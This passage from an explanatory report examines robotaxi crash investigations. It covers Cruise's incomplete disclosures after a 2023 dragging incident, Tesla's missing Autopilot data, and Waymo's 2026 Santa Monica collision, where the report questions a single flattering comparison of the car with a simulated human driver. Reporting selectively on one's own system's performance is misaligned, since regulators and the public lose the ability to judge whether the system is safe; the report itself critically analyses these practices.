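NHTSA received a copy the same day, but the DMV didn't receive one until 13 October. DMV officials maintain that the version they saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. All but one of Cruise's participants said they had shown the full video. Although Cruise had a detailed record of the crash, it had no reliable record of what it had shown the DMV, and a forensic check of Wood's computer couldn't settle the matter.

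The written accounts were incomplete too. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the pull-over and the dragging, although NHTSA's rules call for "post-crash details". A paralegal prepared both reports with little supervision. Cruise added the information to the third report after GM urged it to. On 19 October, Cruise told the CPUC in writing that the car had tried to pull out of the lane. It attached the video but did not mention in writing that the car had dragged anyone.

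Reporters saw a shorter video that ended at the impact. Cruise's press staff also told them that the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact, and kept saying this after learning that it was misleading.

Even the full video couldn't show why the car had moved. People outside Cruise learned that in stages:

| Date | What they learned | Who learned it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | The car moved with her underneath, while trying to pull over | City officials |
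| 16 October | The collision had triggered the pull-over | DMV and highway patrol |
| 7 November | The software had wrongly classified the impact as lateral | The public, through the recall notice |
| 25 January 2024 | The sensors had only her leg in view, and the map was wrong | The public, through Exponent's redacted report |

### Penalties and Cruise's explanation

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over, which it said had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere.

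In December the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it shouldn't face a penalty for incomplete information and misleading public comments. The company offered $75,000 and eventually paid $112,500. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Later that year, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its crash reports. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

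Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that employees set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, and pointed out that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video the same day. Welch (2024) reports in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that GM accepted the criticism of Cruise's leadership and that Cruise paid for Quinn Emanuel's report.

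The law firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Its conclusion about intent is in tension with Cruise's later admission.

### Tesla's missing crash data

Regulators at least knew that Cruise had a recording. In a case against Tesla, the injured side first had to prove that one existed.

In 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

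Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and then deleted its own copy. Tesla had the only complete version but told the plaintiffs that it didn't have it. The plaintiffs' experts recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer showing that the upload had happened, and Tesla then found the package on its servers.

Tesla said it had made a mistake and denied hiding evidence. It blamed the crash on the driver, who was pressing the accelerator and so overriding Autopilot's speed control. Tesla said it would appeal.

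### Who gets to ask the questions

If these cars had logged every alternative they rejected, Cruise would have held the log, just as it held the video. The DMV could have learned from the log that an emergency stop was one of the options, but only once Cruise handed it over.

Exponent had much better access than any regulator is known to have had. Its engineers spent several days at Cruise going through the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, and questioned the people who built the software. This let them trace the pull-over to the map and the car's classification of the collision as a side impact. They still depended on Cruise for the data and documents, and warned that they couldn't guarantee these were accurate or complete. Studying recorded data is also no substitute for replaying the incident with one thing changed.

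Whoever can run the software also decides which counterfactuals to test. In notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Luu quotes messages that Cruise's leaders exchanged the morning after the crash. When the chief operating officer told them that the car had moved after the impact, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position and said the result might be "quite powerful". It was a fair question about the first collision, but a regulator with the same software would probably have started by asking what would have kept the robotaxi still.

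## Santa Monica, 2026: comparing a robotaxi with a simulated human driver

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

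If both figures are right, the robotaxi hit her with less than a fifth of the energy the simulated driver's car would have had, because energy depends on the square of speed. But this compares the robotaxi with only one simulated driver, and other comparisons give different results, including some in which nobody is hurt.

### What happened on 24th Street

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front.

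NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed, so the figure of under 6 mph comes only from Waymo. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists a speed of 6 mph, but that isn't an independent measurement because the document is a copy of the report Waymo filed with NHTSA.

She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. If the car had reached that point a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her without stopping.

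Two federal investigations followed. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not announced a probable cause. NHTSA opened its inquiry five days after the crash, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It also plans to examine whether Waymo's software keeps to posted speed limits in and around school zones. A separate inquiry, reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), began in November.

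### A driver who is always looking at the danger

Waymo's statement doesn't name the model behind the 14 mph figure. The company has published two main models of how people avoid collisions. Waymo described the model as peer-reviewed in January, but the journal that published the newer one didn't accept the paper until May 2026, so the figure probably came from the older one, NIEON. NIEON stands for "Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict", meaning a driver who is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard.

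*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the newer model, explains the idea behind NIEON's response times. By default, drivers expect certain things to happen next, for example that the queue of cars will stay where it is. Response time is measured from the moment events depart from that expectation. In Santa Monica, that was probably about when the girl came into view between the two vehicles.

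Models of this kind add up evidence that something is wrong, and the simulated driver responds when the total reaches a threshold. In an invented example, if the threshold is 1 and the evidence grows by 2 units per second, the response takes half a second. If the danger develops twice as fast, the response takes a quarter of a second. This reproduces the common experimental finding that people respond faster in more urgent situations.

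NIEON mainly determines when the simulated driver responds. The response is an action chosen in advance, such as braking, so the impact speed also depends on how hard the driver brakes. Waymo's statement includes neither the response time nor the braking strength.

### The Reference Driver

The newer model also determines the driver's actions. In a June post, Waymo (2026) calls it the Reference Driver (ReD) and describes it as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver". Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology, and the paper appeared in *Nature Communications*.

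ReD is based on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to keep observing what they expect and prefer. A fish, for example, expects and prefers to be surrounded by water. A driver prefers to keep moving at a chosen speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safe margin and not crash. The model scores each possible plan by its *expected free energy*, which in simplified form is

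expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

A plan has high *pragmatic value* if it is expected to lead to what the driver prefers, and high *epistemic value* if it is expected to give the driver useful information, such as a view past an obstruction. The best plan has the lowest expected free energy.

At each moment, the simulated driver goes through these steps:

1. It estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how quickly it is growing in view. Very slow growth goes unnoticed.
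2. It imagines many ways the other vehicle might move, favouring those that follow traffic rules. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, the driver relies less on that assumption.
3. It works out how badly its current plan now fits its preferences, and adds the result to a running total of surprise.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and takes the best one it finds. Otherwise, it keeps the current plan.

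In one simulated run, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice and another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to change plans. Moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, so the car begins to slow down 1.4 seconds after the vehicle ahead does.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit human behaviour in two situations, then tested it with the same settings in a third:

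| Situation | Human data | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | Published studies of brake response times, and braking strength from US and African road data | Fitting | Like people, the model responded sooner when the gap was short and braked harder in more urgent situations |
| Oncoming vehicle swerves into the driver's lane | A driving simulator study in Leeds, with 21 or 22 people in each of three versions | Fitting | Typical response times and crash patterns were similar, but the model didn't reproduce how steering times varied between versions |
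| Vehicle turns right into the driver's path without giving way | A simulator study in Guelph, Canada, with 26 first responses in each of two versions | Testing | Median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's |

The third result is the most impressive, because the researchers hadn't used those data to tune the model. But it covers only one new situation, and the model's response times varied less than people's. Any single speed from such a model, like the 14 mph that Waymo published without a range, leaves out how much attentive drivers differ.

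### Careful drivers and typical ones

ReD is designed to reproduce human failures. In one version of the Leeds study, the oncoming vehicle headed straight at the driver, and most people crashed. The model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues had it evaluate ten times as many plans, the rate fell to 51.6%, so they concluded that limited planning partly explained the crashes.

The researchers also removed other parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the simulated driver avoided every collision in the harder version of the Guelph test, where people often crashed. Without the assumption that others will follow the rules, it avoided nearly all of them. They kept both features because people behave as if they have them, and because a driver who reacts to every possible danger may swerve or brake when it would be safer to wait.

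Those are good reasons if the aim is to predict what people do. But the researchers fitted the model to volunteers and ordinary drivers and tested how closely it resembled them, not whether it meets a standard of careful driving that a court or regulator would accept. Someone who judges a robotaxi against ReD therefore assumes that the typical behaviour of attentive drivers is careful enough.

The paper offers even less support for using ReD in Santa Monica, because all three situations involve another vehicle, not a pedestrian. Schumann and colleagues say the model needs additional measures of perception to represent how drivers detect someone stepping into the road ahead, and more work on road users hidden behind other objects. Waymo may have extended the model since, but the published tests don't show how well it predicts a driver's response to a child emerging from between two cars.

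### Starting at 15 mph

In the local news article *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton (2026) points out that school zones have a 15 mph limit and argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. A difference of 2 mph matters a great deal over such a short distance.

For a car that brakes at a constant rate,

(starting speed)² − (impact speed)² = 2 × braking rate × distance

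For the robotaxi, using 6 mph as the impact speed, the left-hand side is 17² − 6² = 253. If a car starts at 15 mph and brakes just as hard over the same distance, the square of its impact speed would be

15² − 253 = −28

The calculated square of the slower car's impact speed is negative, which means the car would have stopped before reaching her, using only 89% of the robotaxi's braking distance. If both cars braked at 0.7 g, which is hard but realistic, the robotaxi would have braked for about 12 feet, and the slower car would have stopped a little over a foot short of her.

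This result is a calculation, not a finding by either agency. It assumes that the braking was constant and that the slower car would have begun braking at the same spot. A car that had driven more slowly all the way along the street would have been further back when she stepped out, with more room to brake. The result is the same for any starting speed below about 15.9 mph, and for 15 mph if the robotaxi was really doing 16.5 mph.

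However, the NTSB places the collision about 40 feet beyond the end of the 15 mph zone, where the limit was 25 mph, as Newton also mentions. The car's speed inside the slower zone isn't public. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and sped up to 17 mph before braking, with an acceleration of less than 0.1 g, which most passengers would hardly notice. So the calculation shows that a slightly slower approach would probably have prevented the collision, but not that the car broke the law.

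### Which human?

The same formula applies to Waymo's simulated driver. Waymo doesn't give that driver's approach speed, but "this same situation" suggests 17 mph. In that case, 17² − 14² = 93, which is 37% of the robotaxi's 253. If the simulated driver braked as hard as the robotaxi, it braked over 37% of the distance the robotaxi did. At 0.7 g, that means it started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the robotaxi.

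The advantage Waymo claims could therefore come from a difference of a third of a second in when braking started. The simulated driver would have hit the girl at about 12 mph after braking a tenth of a second sooner, and at about 16 mph after braking a tenth of a second later. That timing depends directly on the threshold for surprise, which the modellers choose.

The table keeps the 0.3-second delay and the braking strength fixed and changes only the approach speed. Both cars are at the same distance from the girl when the robotaxi begins to brake.

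| Approach speed | Robotaxi's impact speed | Attentive human's impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops short | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops short | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops short | Stops short |

The robotaxi does at least as well as the human in every row. But an attentive person driving at 13 mph would have hit the girl at about the same speed as the robotaxi did, and one driving at 11 mph would not have touched her. The robotaxi's faster response had about the same effect as a human driver approaching 4 mph slower.

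The top row favours Waymo, because even a fully attentive driver travelling at the legal limit would have hit her at almost 25 mph. Many people drive at the limit, so comparing the robotaxi with everyone who uses 24th Street might make it look better than the 14 mph figure does, while comparing it with parents who know that children are getting out of the queue might make it look worse.

### Better than a person, or careful enough?

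There is a good case for using a human comparator. Robotaxis replace human drivers, so the public needs to know whether they drive better. Even a perfect driver can't avoid every pedestrian who runs out from behind a vehicle, and comparing the car with a person helps separate unavoidable crashes from the car's failures. Waymo compares ReD to a crash-test dummy, which provides a standard test for different cars. ReD can run on thousands of scenarios without people labelling each one by hand. A company that fixed the model in advance and published every result would find it harder to pick a flattering comparator after each crash.

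Waymo published only one result, so readers can't tell how often the simulated human does better than the car. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* describes a divided local reaction, with critics calling for a suspension and some road safety advocates siding with Waymo. The published comparison couldn't settle that argument, and the missing results are only part of the reason.

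Waymo builds the model it uses to judge its own cars. Four of the ReD paper's seven authors work there, including the corresponding author. The TU Delft researchers and the journal's reviewers provide some outside scrutiny, and the paper discloses the model's limits. But reviewers of a general model don't check how a company applies it to a particular crash.

Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation. Waymo has released the research code for ReD under a licence that permits non-commercial uses such as research and teaching, so a university could run it, but an expert hired for a lawsuit may not be allowed to. The code is also probably for a different model from the one that produced the 14 mph figure. Anyone checking that figure would also need the settings and the crash data, including the moment the girl became visible. Waymo holds these, as Cruise did in San Francisco.

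The most important objection is that a careful person might have approached more slowly. A model that puts a human in the car at 17 mph, just before the girl appears, keeps the robotaxi's earlier decisions, so it tests the driver's reactions but not their judgement about the queue, the school or the time of day. Waymo says ReD can also represent drivers who anticipate a risk and avoid getting into danger. A fairer test would start the simulated driver at the turn onto 24th Street and let it choose its own speed. Researchers would first need to check the model against real people driving past queues of cars outside schools.

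An investigator also needs to know what the robotaxi should have done, which even a perfect model of a human driver could not fully establish. The robotaxi may have reacted faster than any human could and still have been going too fast for a street full of children. It also has abilities that people lack, so a standard based on human reactions may be too low.

NHTSA's inquiry into "appropriate caution" is closer to the second question. As a contrastive question, it might be "Why did the car approach at 17 mph and not 12?" The simulated human can't help with that, because the answer is in the car's own software. There are several possibilities:

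- The software recognised the end of the 15 mph zone on its map and sped up because the limit had changed.
- It detected the queue but gave almost no probability to someone stepping out of it.
- It predicted that someone might step out, evaluated a slower approach, and decided that the delay wasn't worth it.
- It had no rule or learned tendency to slow down beside stopped cars near a school.

Each would call for a different remedy. Replaying the incident with changes could help distinguish them. For example, investigators could move the school zone boundary 100 feet north or place a visible child beside the queue, then check whether the car slows down.

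NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the relevant evidence. Waymo's published reply reproduces the agency's requests. They include video of the 30 seconds before contact, alongside the car's planned paths and speed and the paths it predicted for other road users. NHTSA also asked for an explanation of the decisions that led to the collision, any simulations Waymo had run, and details of how the cars detect school zones and groups of children. The requests don't mention slower speeds that the planner evaluated and rejected, although Waymo might have to include them under a request for other "planning" information that influenced the decision. The spaces for Waymo's answers to these requests are blank in the public copy.
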